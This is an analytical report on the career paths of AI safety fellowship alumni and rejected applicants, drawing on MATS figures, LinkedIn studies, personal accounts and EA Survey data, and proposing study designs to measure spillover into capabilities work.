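MATS said in a recruitment notice for its winter 2026 programme that 80 per cent of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Its summer 2026 notice gave a figure of about 80 per cent of alumni, without limiting it to earlier graduates, and a total of 446 fellows. The limit was useful because people who have just finished a fellowship often have no settled job. Neither figure comes with a definition of safety work, so it is unclear whether independent researchers count, as they did in the 2024 figure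 of 78 per cent. If they don't, the share with safety jobs has risen from about half to four-fifths.

Both notices are advertisements, and neither gives a figure for capabilities work, the destination that matters most for spillover. The earlier one mentions more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, RAND and the British government's AI Security Institute, but it doesn't give the number at the three companies.

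MATS staff have since said that the organisation's long-term career data show eight alumni employed in safety for every one in capabilities. If 80 per cent of alumni work on safety, at most about 10 per cent, or some 45 of the 446 fellows, work on capabilities. This is several times the 1.4 per cent that people still quote from the 2024 survey. The ratio among employed respondents in that survey was 35 to 1, or about 12 to 1 if all three alumni who chose "capabilities" are counted.

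The difference between 12 to 1 and 8 to 1 may be due to chance. If the true ratio had been 8 to 1 in 2024, a random sample of 38 employed alumni would have contained three or fewer capabilities workers more than a third of the time. But the share of alumni working on capabilities may also have risen, since alumni have had more time to change jobs and frontier AI companies have hired many people. Non-respondents in 2024 may also have worked on capabilities more often than respondents did. Whether 8 to 1 is good or bad depends on how much harm one capabilities worker does compared with the good one safety worker does, which people in the field dispute.

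MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, from a little over a quarter of its past participants. The results are public only through *Where do MATS alumni go*, which belongs to the same unsigned collection as the admissions analyses. Parts of that collection read as if software wrote them.

Its table of employers can't be right. It covers 106 of the respondents, grouped by the last programme they took part in, and gives the percentage of each group at an AI safety organisation and at a frontier AI company. These percentages work out to about 101 people at a safety organisation and about 86 at a frontier company, so at least 81 would have to be at both. The table has all 18 people from the most recent group at a frontier company, but the summary below it reports only that between 50 and 80 per cent or more of respondents in each group work at safety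 organisations. The table may count every kind of employer that people ticked, or the program that made it may have misread the answers. The MATS overview of the whole collection mentions a different software fault that would have silently emptied several columns if no one had caught it.

Alumni most often credited MATS with increasing their research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The summary misreports this table too, saying that alumni credited MATS mainly with connections and a stronger résumé and named skills less often.

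Even a correct table would be biased towards success. According to the overview, the survey should be treated as an upper limit because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. Also, 33 of the 106 were in the summer 2025 programme or its extension, so they were still fellows or had only just finished when the survey went out, and had hardly had time to leave the field. The responses show that MATS has kept surveying its alumni, but they can't support any figure for how many went where.

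### Nine fellowships compared

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay's comparison of several programmes, has the advantage of being independent of them. In 2025 he collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of participants in MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, PIBBSS or IAPS, which range from technical research to policy and journalism. After extracting the data with software, he judged whether each person worked in AI safety. By his count, about 80 per cent did, most of them at non-profit organisations. He worked quickly and without a formal definition of AI safety work, and he describes the figure as a rough indication.

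Clay was encouraged that his figure was close to MATS's own. But the two aren't independent, since a third of his profiles (218 of 647) are from MATS. Both figures may also miss the same people. Clay found only alumni who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, and he estimates they are between a third and half of the total. One reader pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni at the time, about twice as many as Clay had found. The reader suspected that people who had left AI safety no longer bothered to list the fellowship, though senior people might also have removed it to avoid unwanted messages.

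The bounds for Clay's figure are as wide as those for the 2024 survey. Suppose his profiles cover half of all alumni. The true share in AI safety would then be 40 per cent if everyone he missed had left the field, and 90 per cent if they had all stayed. If the profiles cover only a third, the range is 27 to 93 per cent. His sample also includes people who were still on a fellowship, which may raise the share in AI safety regardless of what they do afterwards.

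In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that about 30 alumni, or 4.5 per cent, were at frontier AI companies but not explicitly on safety teams. Some of the 30 may work on security or policy, or do safety research under a vague title. The estimate omits capabilities work at startups, chip makers and other firms. It is higher than the 1.4 per cent of 2024 and lower than the 10 per cent possible under the later MATS ratio, but the three figures count different things in different groups. It seems likely that a few per cent of people who complete a fellowship do capabilities work, and 10 per cent is quite possible. None of the figures measures how many of these people would have taken a safety job instead.

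### Independent research as a career or a waiting room

Counting the 21 independent researchers as having stayed in the field puts the share of MATS alumni who stayed in 2024 at 78 per cent, and leaving them out of that count lowers it to 49 per cent. The published percentage does not separate independent researchers with grants, who have an AI safety role much as an employee does, from those who live on savings and are still applying for one.

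The fullest evidence on the difference comes from a small group of MATS fellows. After the main programme, MATS lets some fellows continue their research for about four months. For the extension from April to July 2024, it accepted 36 of the 50 applicants, mostly based on their mentors' endorsement, their research plans and funding they had secured themselves, so they were some of the best-placed people in the field. MATS asked them about their plans as the extension ended and followed up with 18 of them about five months later.

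Nearly all of those who described their plans named a job at an existing organisation as their first or second choice. Hardly any had got exactly what they wanted by December. Several had tried to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Of the 18, six were doing independent research, four were pursuing a PhD and three had no paid position. Several said they were between positions, or doing independent research while they looked for a permanent post. Most of those who had considered independent research beforehand had worried about its stability, since it depends on grants and money for computing.

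Many of them, then, did independent research while they waited for a job. It was also what people most often did when they didn't get the job they wanted. Eleven of the 18 still worked full-time on AI safety, and another four did some safety-related work. One person had taken a technical job outside safety at a frontier AI company. This is the nearest thing to a case of spillover into capabilities work in the MATS follow-ups, but MATS does not say whether that person had first failed to get a safety role. A few had considered working on another cause or earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), but MATS reports no one who had done either by December.

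Eighteen people are too few to generalise from, and half of the group did not take part in the follow-up. Five months is also a short period, because someone with savings or the end of a grant can keep going that long, and the pressure to take any job grows afterwards. MATS regards the three people without paid positions as a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme, and attributes part of the problem to the gap between the number of researchers and the number of safety jobs.

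There is also evidence that independent research can last or lead to new organisations. In the 2024 survey, 29 per cent of alumni were working independently, although all had finished the main programme at least several months earlier and some had finished years earlier. The share would probably have been much lower if people had used independent research only to fill a short gap between jobs. Some independent researchers also create the organisations that they might otherwise have applied to. Marius Hobbhahn began AI safety research in 2022 on a grant, alongside a PhD, then paused the PhD, took part in MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which now employs other people. MATS says that about 10 per cent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. Founders are a minority, though, and someone who spends two years on short grants without starting anything may just have been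 waiting for a job.

Fellowships can serve the same purpose. Clay found that 11.1 per cent of alumni went on to another fellowship. The figure was 6.9 per cent for MATS and 20.2 per cent for ERA, which seems to lead into other fellowships. One person who replied to his analysis said that about 10 per cent of each MATS group has been through MATS before, and compared them to students who do several internships before they graduate. Another reader wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would do better with a grant. Both may be right about different people. A second fellowship can teach someone a new kind of research, but it also provides another three months of income, and LinkedIn profiles don't show which of these someone took it for.

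## What is known about people who were rejected

Talent programmes publish some information about their alumni but almost none about the applicants they reject. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic fellowship. The auditor used AI to search their public documents, then checked every figure against the live page. None of the 17 had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group.

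The audit's other counts were nearly as low. Two programmes gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two stated the limits of their methods next to their main figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had set its measures of success in advance. Programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect relied on what participants told them. Only AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, claims that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term or give the number of graduates.

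The auditor argues that the material for a comparison already exists, because all these programmes reject most of their applicants, score them and keep their contact details. BlueDot did not reject most applicants in 2022, when it accepted 76 per cent, but most programmes could probably look up a few hundred rejected people.

MATS replied in the comments that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. The audit may therefore understate what funders know. MATS also suggested that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programmes had less reason to commission one. MATS agreed that a capable independent team would be the best judge of its work, but thought such people would be hard to hire.

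Another commenter proposed that MATS admit people at random from its best applicants for one round, then follow both those admitted and those rejected for several years. Such a trial could show, among other things, whether the fellowship keeps people out of capabilities work. MATS objected that its mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows, that important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that every group of fellows counts if very powerful AI is only a few years away. The auditor pointed out that these objections don't apply to looking up people MATS has already rejected. ML4Good, which runs short training courses, published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next intake.

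BlueDot has come closest to following up on rejected applicants. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) describes checking the LinkedIn profiles of a few people it had rejected some months earlier. These people seemed to be trying seriously to get into AI safety or to have succeeded already, and he concluded that BlueDot should probably have accepted them. He gives no numbers and doesn't explain how he picked the profiles. Rejection from an introductory course also closes off fewer options than rejection from a paid fellowship.

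The only large number on what rejected people do next comes from a question on the MATS application form. In summer 2026, 567 applicants said they had applied before. The four preceding programmes received 4,812 completed applications and must have rejected about 4,500, so there was roughly one returning applicant for every eight rejections. The share of people who return is probably higher, since some people were rejected several times. But some of the 567 had last applied before those four programmes, and a few had already been fellows. The figure also doesn't count people who tried a different programme next, so it doesn't show that those who didn't return to MATS gave up.

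### What rejected applicants have reported

The rest of the evidence is personal accounts, mostly from people who chose to write on forums that AI safety and EA supporters read. Someone who has left to work at a bank or on a pretraining team has little reason to post there.

In an EA Forum discussion about funders' focus on "top talent", a commenter asked whether anyone had studied the people who narrowly miss out, and whether they go into capabilities work because they can find AI jobs there. Nobody cited a study. One person replied that many of their acquaintances in this position were software engineers or had short grants to improve their skills, and that a couple had begun master's degrees or PhDs. The respondent acknowledged leaving out anyone who had stopped engaging with AI safety or EA, and guessed that more of those who narrowly miss out would work as machine-learning engineers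 if there were more such jobs relative to ordinary software jobs. If that is right, the number who move into capabilities work depends partly on how many people AI companies are hiring, and may have risen since.

In *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024), an anonymous applicant using the name Ávila described looking mainly for AI safety jobs and internships, and counted 18 rejections, 12 of them from EA organisations and most of them in the first round. By June 2024, Ávila had received about nine more rejections and three acceptances. Someone with 18 rejections can therefore still be weeks or months away from an offer, and a survey taken before the offer would record a failure. Ávila didn't name the three opportunities, to stay anonymous, so they may not all have been in AI safety. Ávila published the post before the search was over, for fear of losing the motivation to write after getting a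 job. Other applicants may never write about their rejections for the same reason.

In a reply to Ávila, a reader reported sending nearly 30 applications after a master's degree and getting one offer, from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving. GovAI, which works on AI governance, was among the organisations that rejected them. This could be a case of someone moving to another cause, but the reader had applied to many kinds of organisation and may not have preferred AI safety to begin with.

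Other people got in after several rejections. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* is by someone in South Africa who applied to every open fellowship, was turned down by several and then got into MATS. They resigned from their job only after being accepted, so the earlier rejections had taken up time but had not lost them any income. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* describes a recruiter for Apollo Research who had also failed to get an offer in 2022. Accounts like these are easy to find because their authors stayed in the field and had advice to give.

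*An AI safety career switch postmortem* is the clearest account of giving up. In it, a Canadian software developer with a philosophy degree describes taking a master's in international affairs to work on AI policy. The developer wrote a thesis on how governments should prepare for AI crises, sent research summaries to a senior official and completed a government internship. After graduating, the developer applied for every government job related to technology policy and to every organisation connected with the International AI Safety Report that was hiring. None offered an interview. A year after the internship ended, the developer stopped trying, partly from exhaustion.

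The developer blames a shortage of AI policy jobs in Canada and a lack of direct policy experience. The shortage therefore pushed them out of AI policy, but the account doesn't include what they did next. Returning to ordinary software work would not count as spillover. Their skills could also have led to capabilities work, although five years of programming had left them burnt out.

Another applicant left a cybersecurity job in late 2022 with a grant to spend a year learning alignment research. ChatGPT appeared two months later and brought many more people into the field. After a year of rejections, occasional work for a safety organisation and final-round interviews at large AI companies, the applicant couldn't decide whether to continue. They had also briefly run an AI startup but declined to say more about it. The startup could be the only move into capabilities work in any of these accounts,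 depending on what it made.

### Experienced professionals who ran out of time or money

In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety and to 7 people on the hiring side. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience in fields such as law, government, technology and healthcare. Most of them came forward after an earlier article by the same interviewers about hiring problems in AI safety, so the group probably includes more frustrated people than average and fewer who found a job quickly or gave up long ago.

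Seven of the 18 professionals eventually could no longer sustain the effort. Five had started building something independently, such as a consultancy or a paid service, and three were exploring that option. These groups may overlap, so the counts can't be added together. Three had received career-transition grants or paid fellowships. The interviewers didn't separate people who had already found a role from those still looking, so seven out of 18 isn't a dropout rate.

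Those five consultancies and services are also hard to classify, because someone who starts a company to advise safety organisations has stayed in the field, while someone who sells AI tools to businesses may be doing capabilities work. The interviewers mention nobody who moved to another cause. Their evidence that people left the field is mostly second-hand. Former participants in career-transition programmes said that many people in their groups, some with long experience in technology or finance, had decided that AI safety was closed to them and pursued careers elsewhere.

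Money seems to matter more for this group than for students. At least three of the 18 had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One described an eight-month, eight-stage selection process for a job managing a small team. Anyone without savings has to find other work during a process that long, even if it ends in an offer.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes a less risky attempt. She kept taking commercial work while she volunteered to redesign pages for two AI safety organisations, took courses and attended a conference. After about six months, she had promising leads but no confirmed contract, though hers is not a case of repeated rejection. She was still optimistic, but doubted that many people would persist as long as she had.

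Commenting on her post, a communications specialist described professionals who had become discouraged and left for other sectors, and said that one of her mentors was leaving AI safety because the mentor needed an income. Another commenter thought a web designer or personnel manager was unlikely to go into capabilities work, but had seen people worry that MATS fellows would learn research skills and then join xAI. A pretraining team does have little use for most event organisers or lawyers, though AI companies hire some of them for other work. Among rejected applicants, machine-learning researchers are the most likely to move into capabilities work, but none of the 18 interviews appears to describe one who did.

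### Do most people who train for alignment end up in capabilities?

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, reported a much stronger claim. They wrote that someone had advised them not to learn technical AI skills, because most people who do so to work on alignment end up in capabilities instead. The commenter did not name the adviser or cite any data. They also asked whether Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had gone into capabilities because they couldn't find safety jobs.

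Another user answered that hardly any alignment jobs existed when Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, and doubted that Altman had ever looked for one. The commenter suggested that the adviser had probably meant instead that both men became interested in AI because of ideas about safety and later chose capabilities. That would be a criticism of spreading those ideas, and has little to do with a shortage of jobs. Nobody in the exchange gave evidence for the original claim.

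The alumni figures don't support it either. Among people who complete a fellowship, the share in capabilities work is probably a few per cent and at most about 10 per cent. BlueDot's 2022 course is a better test, because it admitted most of its applicants, including many beginners. Two years later, BlueDot found that 123 of the 342 people from the course were working on AI safety. For most of the 342 to have gone into capabilities, at least 172 of the other 219 (79 per cent) would have to be doing such work, which is hard to believe because they presumably included students and people who had no plans to work in AI. Even for more of the 342 to have gone into capabilities than into safety, at least 124 of the 219 (57 per cent) would have to be in capabilities. BlueDot may have counted some capabilities staff among its 123, but it would have had to misclassify a great many to make either claim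 plausible.

The claim could be closer to the truth for people who spend a year learning to train large models, apply only for research posts and receive no offers, because they have skills that AI companies want. Nobody has counted them. Many of the acquaintances described in the "top talent" discussion were software engineers or had short grants, but they were all one person's contacts.

Some people in the field also recommend capabilities work to those who can't find a safety role. In a reply to the former cybersecurity specialist, one commenter argued that it was the best option for most junior people worried about AI risk, provided they avoided the most harmful jobs and preferably built applications. The commenter assumed that ten times as many people worked on capabilities as on alignment, so each extra person would make about a tenth as much difference there. A year of capabilities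 work followed by a year of alignment work would then do 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 times as much good as the alignment year alone, and would give the person experience in both.

The calculation depends on the person later moving to alignment. Another commenter objected that people gradually adopt their colleagues' views, and mentioned an acquaintance who became more favourable to advertising while working at Google and less so after leaving. A third had found that earlier research on image models helped little with language models. If many rejected applicants follow the first commenter's advice, some of the people who go into capabilities work will intend to move to safety later. Whether they do will depend on how the job changes them and on whether safety posts are available.

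### What programmes do for the people they reject

Most programmes try to keep rejected applicants interested in AI safety. One applicant collected rejection letters from more than twenty organisations and found that nearly half recommended BlueDot's courses. Many also pointed to 80,000 Hours, and publishing work online was another common suggestion. This advice is useful to newcomers, but not to someone who has already taken the courses and is applying for senior posts. A few organisations sent only short rejections with no advice.

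Other programmes do much more. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach and others that put near misses on a waiting list or suggest a different track. MARS, a part-time research programme, writes to rejected applicants again about a month later. MATS sent long comments, largely written with language models, on the work test of one applicant who had reached its third round. Horizon, which prepares people for policy careers, invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington at its own expense. It also gives them $400 of credit for application reviews and adds them to lists of available candidates.

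*AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* provides one letter for applicants who were nearly accepted and another for those who need much more training. The templates are meant to keep applicants from dropping out of AI safety, though the post acknowledges that letters alone won't prevent it. *Lateral workshop applications* gives all applicants general feedback so that the programme doesn't have to write to each one separately. It encourages people to mention signs of commitment that required sacrifice, such as organising a reading group on Saturdays or taking time off work to study. Several professionals complained about such expectations because people with children or little money find them hardest to meet.

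Individual feedback is rarer. Seven of the people interviewed in 2026 called the lack of it one of the field's main problems, because applicants couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had presented themselves badly or had just been unlucky. Employers have reasons to be cautious, since feedback takes time when hundreds of people apply and a careless sentence can expose them to a discrimination claim.

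Shared candidate lists could more directly help applicants who were nearly accepted. Many application forms have a box that lets the organisation share a candidate's details with others, and one forum user was invited to apply for jobs that way. Kairos, which runs several AI safety programmes, is building a database of participants and job applicants who agree to be included. Ávila was willing to share a CV for up to a year, but not work tests or evaluations, because a single bad result could then count against an applicant everywhere. Programmes might also hesitate to rely on one another's judgement. If they did trust shared evaluations, their decisions would become even more alike, and an applicant whom one programme misjudged would have fewer independent chances.

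Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this changes what applicants do next. A programme could easily test letters by choosing at random which applicants receive the detailed version. MATS rejects about 2,000 people in a large round. If 12 per cent of those who get a standard letter apply again, based on the rough figure of one in eight, a trial with 1,000 people in each group could reliably detect a rise to about 16 per cent. Reapplication is a poor measure of success, though, because persuading weak candidates to keep applying only increases the number of applicants. Leaders of training programmes had instead advised some interviewees to consider other directions. A trial should therefore also record what people are working on a year or two later.

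### How to study applicants near the cut-off

As a simple first study, a programme could draw 400 names at random from its rejected applicants and look up their public career profiles. At 15 minutes each, this would take 100 hours. If 5 per cent were in capabilities work, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Without a comparison group, the study would show how many rejected applicants had moved, but not whether rejection was the reason.

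To measure the effect of rejection, researchers would have to compare applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off. The auditor proposes using scores that programmes already hold and checking whether people work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. To detect moves into other fields, researchers would also have to record whether people went into capabilities work, other causes, ordinary jobs or further study. They should follow everyone for at least three years, since savings and grants can postpone a change of career.

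The comparison makes sense only if small differences in score are a poor guide to ability, and there is some evidence that they are. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers, the new ratings typically differed from the old ones by about a point on a ten-point scale. The researcher had initially rated the two who later did best as "somewhat above average" and "below average". Jones found that 14 per cent of the applicants BlueDot had rated most highly produced a high-quality project, compared with 12 per cent of other participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But facilitators singled out 11 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second as especially promising, so the ratings had some value. The ratings also covered only people BlueDot had accepted.

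The required number of people depends on the outcome. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing one that isn't there. For two equal groups in which shares p₁ and p₂ have the outcome, each group then needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The shares below are hypothetical, and the last column applies to a full regression discontinuity analysis. Such an analysis fits a line to the results on each side of the cut-off and compares the two lines where they meet it, in case higher-scoring applicants do better even within a narrow range. If applicants are spread evenly over that range, this takes about four times as many people.

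| Outcome | Just admitted | Just rejected | People per group | People per group, allowing for scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 5% | 10% | 432 | 1,728 |
| Full-time AI safety work | 55% | 50% | 1,562 | 6,248 |
| Full-time AI safety work | 60% | 50% | 385 | 1,540 |

A five-point difference is easier to detect in capabilities work than in a more common outcome, because rare outcomes vary less from sample to sample, but no single fellowship has enough people to detect it. In summer 2026 MATS waitlisted 63 applicants, who could be compared with the 63 lowest-ranked applicants who received offers. A comparison of groups that small could reliably detect a rise in capabilities work only if it were from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent or more. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would take seven rounds of this size, and more if the analysis adjusted for applicants' scores.

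Pooling data across programmes would make the simple comparison practical. If ten programmes each had 20 people on each side of the cut-off twice a year, they would supply 400 people per group annually. The capabilities comparison would then need a little over a year of applicants, and detecting a five-point difference in AI safety work would need about four years. The programmes could use past rounds instead of waiting for new applicants. Allowing for scores would raise the requirement to more than four years of applicants for the capabilities comparison and almost sixteen for the AI safety one.

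Near misses who get into another fellowship make the difference between admitted and rejected applicants harder to detect. If 30 per cent of them do and then have the same careers as people admitted the first time, a true difference of five points appears as only 3.5, and the study needs about twice as many people to detect it. Researchers shouldn't drop these applicants from the rejected group, because those who find another place are probably stronger or more persistent. Applicants who later get in from the waiting list should stay in that group too.

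Missing profiles could be a bigger problem. If researchers can't trace 10 per cent of the rejected group, the true share in capabilities work is uncertain by up to ten points, twice the difference they are looking for. They would at least start with a full list of names, which Clay did not have. Whoever classifies the jobs shouldn't know who was admitted, and the researchers should publish their definitions before looking at the results. Otherwise they might count an ambiguous job at Anthropic as safety work for a former fellow but as capabilities work for a rejected applicant.

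Applicants supplied their information for an admission decision, so programmes need either new consent or a documented legal basis for using it in research. Asking for consent afterwards would reintroduce non-response bias. A consent box on the application form would largely avoid this, since applicants would decide before they knew the result.

A member of ML4Good's team objected to the design for a different reason, saying that in a group of 15, the best three participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and those three are never near the cut-off. When another commenter made a similar point, the auditor answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find a safety role without the programme. Near misses are the right people to study for spillover, because they would fill most of any additional places. The results wouldn't apply to applicants far below the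 cut-off, who wouldn't get in even if a few places were added and whom AI companies are probably less keen to hire.

Finally, the study could miss spillover if fellowships also lead people into capabilities work. If 3 per cent of near misses moved into capabilities because they found no safety role, and 3 per cent of fellows did so because the fellowship helped them get hired, the two groups would look the same. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask everyone they found in a capabilities job which safety roles they had applied for and whether they would have accepted one.

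## Effective altruism surveys on changing cause

None of the accounts by rejected applicants clearly describes a move from AI safety to biosecurity or animal welfare. If many people had made such a move, it might show up in the EA Survey, in which people who identify with effective altruism report which causes they consider most important. The survey has data on hundreds of people who changed cause, but most of its questions on causes concern opinions, which can change independently of people's jobs.

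### Who answers the survey

The non-profit Rethink Charity started the Effective Altruism Survey in 2014, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs it. The survey is nominally annual, but its index page on the EA Forum, *Effective Altruism Survey*, lists reports only for 2014, 2015, 2017 to 2020, 2022 and 2024.

Nobody has a list of everyone who identifies with EA, so Rethink Priorities can't draw a random sample. It advertises the survey widely and analyses the answers it gets. Many people don't respond. Response rates probably differ between groups, according to *Demographics*, Rethink Priorities' technical note on how representative the respondents are. The 2019 survey had 2,513 respondents who identified with EA. About half belonged to the EA Facebook group, and a fairly large number were new to the movement or took little part in it.

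The survey's respondents overlap only partly with the people AI safety programmes reject. Someone who gave up on AI safety and now campaigns for farm animals may well still identify with EA and answer the survey. Someone who now trains models at a frontier AI company, or writes software for a bank, is less likely to. Applicants who came to AI safety from computer science, with no contact with EA, were never in the survey's population. The survey is therefore better at detecting moves between EA causes than moves into capabilities work.

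### The 2019 question about switching

In its *EA Survey 2019*, Rethink Priorities asked respondents whether the cause they most prioritised when they "first became involved with EA" was different from the one they most prioritised at the time of the survey. Those who said it was different could write in the earlier cause. Of the 1,944 people who answered, 810 (42 per cent) had changed their top cause. Highly engaged respondents were more likely to have done so than less engaged ones.

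Of those who had changed cause, 784 named their earlier one. Global poverty accounted for 57 per cent of these answers and climate change for 11 per cent. Rethink Priorities didn't ask which cause people had moved to, so it inferred this from two other questions. In one, respondents rated specific causes on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. In the other, they had to pick one of five broad categories: global poverty, animal welfare, the long-term future (which includes catastrophic and existential risks), "meta" work such as building up EA itself, or something else.

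Of the people who had changed cause, 53 per cent chose the long-term future when they had to pick one category (54 per cent in the report's summary). Only 16 per cent of the people who chose global poverty had ever changed cause, compared with 55 per cent of those who chose the long-term future. In the ratings of specific causes, AI risk was the most common current top priority among people who had switched away from global poverty or animal welfare. The author confirmed this in a comment under Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, the forum version of the same report. Those who put AI risk first were far from a majority, because people had spread out over many causes.

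More people moved towards long-term causes than away from them. Global poverty and climate change together made up 68 per cent of the earlier causes, so at most 32 per cent of the people who switched started with a long-term cause, while 53 per cent ended up with one. People who moved from one long-term cause to another count in both figures, so they don't affect the difference. Some respondents regard climate change as a long-term problem, but even if all of them did, at most 43 per cent of the people who switched would have started with a long-term cause.

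By the same arithmetic, at most 32 per cent of the 784, or about 250 people, can have left AI risk. The real number must have been well below that, since the 32 per cent also includes everyone who had started with animal welfare or any of the other causes.

A move from AI safety to biosecurity is harder to detect in these figures. Among people whose top priority was AI risk, 85 per cent chose the long-term future as their broad category, as did 55 per cent of those whose top priority was biosecurity. Someone who switched between the two would therefore often stay in the same broad category. The ratings of specific causes could reveal such a move, but only for people who wrote in AI risk as their earlier cause and now gave a single top priority.

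The results are also old. In 2019 neither MATS nor BlueDot's alignment course existed, and the people who had changed cause had been in EA for 3.6 years on average. Most of these changes happened before there were long queues for AI safety fellowships, so a shortage of places can't have caused many of them.

### What respondents planned to do

But jobs were already scarce in EA as a whole. In Rethink Charity's careers and skills supplement to the same survey, 1,756 people answered a question about what kept them from becoming more involved in EA. Of these, 29 per cent said too few jobs suited them and 23 per cent said it was too hard to get an EA job. Both were among the four most common barriers.

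The supplement reports that of the 887 people who had applied to an EA organisation or planned to work at one, 280 had already worked at one and 607 had not. Some of the 607 had been rejected, but others had only made plans. An EA organisation here means one that belongs to the movement, whatever cause it works on, so the figures cover much more than AI safety.

On average, these 607 people gave their highest ratings to AI risk and to research on which causes matter most, as did people who had worked at EA organisations. If rejection had turned many of them against AI safety, their average rating of AI risk would probably be lower. But they rated global poverty and climate change higher than people who had worked at EA organisations did. Rejection might have pushed some of them towards those causes. EA organisations may also prefer applicants who share their priorities, or people who care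 most about poverty may have been less interested in applying. Rethink Charity would need to separate applicants from non-applicants, and know what the applicants thought before they applied, to tell these explanations apart.

Rethink Charity also asked which career paths people planned to follow, and they could choose several. Half of the 1,877 who answered chose only one. Of the 688 people who planned to work at an EA non-profit:

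- 242 (35 per cent) also considered think tanks, lobbying or advocacy;
- 219 (32 per cent) also considered earning to give;
- 147 (21 per cent) listed no other path.

The most common alternatives were therefore other kinds of employer. None of them requires a change of cause, since a think tank can work on AI policy and someone earning to give can donate to AI safety. However, earning to give could lead to capabilities work, because AI companies pay engineers well and 42 per cent of those who planned to earn to give had a background in software engineering. The survey had no category for people who planned to earn to give at an AI company.

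Very few respondents were established in AI safety. Of the 1,206 people who described their experience, 103 had at least three years of work or graduate study in machine learning, but only 13 had that much in technical AI safety. Those 13 don't include everyone who might have moved into other work, since junior applicants could have been rejected with less than three years of experience. Still, a survey with so few AI safety specialists couldn't have provided much evidence about where such people go.

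### Ratings up to 2024

Rethink Priorities has continued to ask respondents to rate causes. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 survey, in which about 1,850 people did so. Around 70 per cent rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, and about as many rated global health and poverty that highly. Biosecurity followed with 62 per cent. Animal welfare's average rating was slightly lower than biosecurity's, but it was among the highest-rated causes for the first time.

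AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since they were first included. Ratings for climate change, mental health, nuclear security and research on which causes matter most have fallen since about 2020. Ratings for biosecurity rose until 2022 and then fell. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk and animal welfare higher than less engaged ones did.

There seems to have been no survey after the 2024 one. A reader of Ballan's summary asked why there was none in 2025, and a February 2026 copy of the index page listed nothing newer than the 2024 series. The 2024 survey opened on 9 December 2024, although its report on causes appeared a year later. The survey therefore can't show how people reacted to rejections in 2025 and 2026, when competition for fellowships was much stronger than in 2019.

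The switching question doesn't appear in the published cause results for 2020, 2022 or 2024 either. *EA Survey 2022* mentions that the survey was much shorter that year than in earlier years. Manifund's *2024 version of the EA Survey*, the organisers' crowdfunding page, listed career choices among the topics to be covered. But the series announced in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024* had no separate report on careers. The published career results concern broad strategies, such as research (18.5 per cent) and earning to give (15 per cent), which people can follow in any cause.

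### The pattern a large spillover would produce

If scarce jobs had pushed many people out of AI safety, the evidence would depend on where they went and whether they also changed their priorities.

| What rejected applicants did | What the surveys should show if many did it | What they do show |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to biosecurity and changed priorities | AI risk as a common earlier cause; higher ratings for biosecurity | Poverty and climate change were 68% of earlier causes in 2019; biosecurity's rating fell after 2022 |
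| Moved to animal welfare and changed priorities | Lower ratings for AI risk; higher ratings for animal welfare | Both ratings rose |
| Took a job in another cause but kept their priorities | Many people who rate AI risk highest but work on something else | Not reported |
| Went into capabilities work | No trace, since it isn't a cause on the list | No trace |

The survey data show no large shift in priorities away from AI risk. This is evidence against large numbers of rejected applicants switching to other causes, at least among people who still answered the survey by the end of 2024. It is much weaker evidence against smaller movements, which averages can hide.

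One reason is that different people answer each time. Suppose that in one year 1,000 people rate AI risk at 5 and 2,000 rate it at 3, for an average of 3.67. If 1,150 of the less worried people skip the next survey and everyone else gives the same rating as before, the average rises to 4.08, although nobody has changed their mind. These totals are close to the real ones, since about 3,000 people rated causes in 2022 and about 1,850 in 2024. Nobody knows who dropped out. But in 2019 disagreement about causes was the second most common reason respondents gave for losing interest in EA, so people who care little about AI risk may well have left more often than others. Rethink Priorities acknowledged when discussing an earlier change in the ratings that it can't distinguish changes of mind from changes in who responds without following the same people over time.

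ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after the 2022 survey opened, and many people have become more worried about AI since then. Their higher ratings could also mask lower ones from a few hundred rejected applicants who had lost interest.

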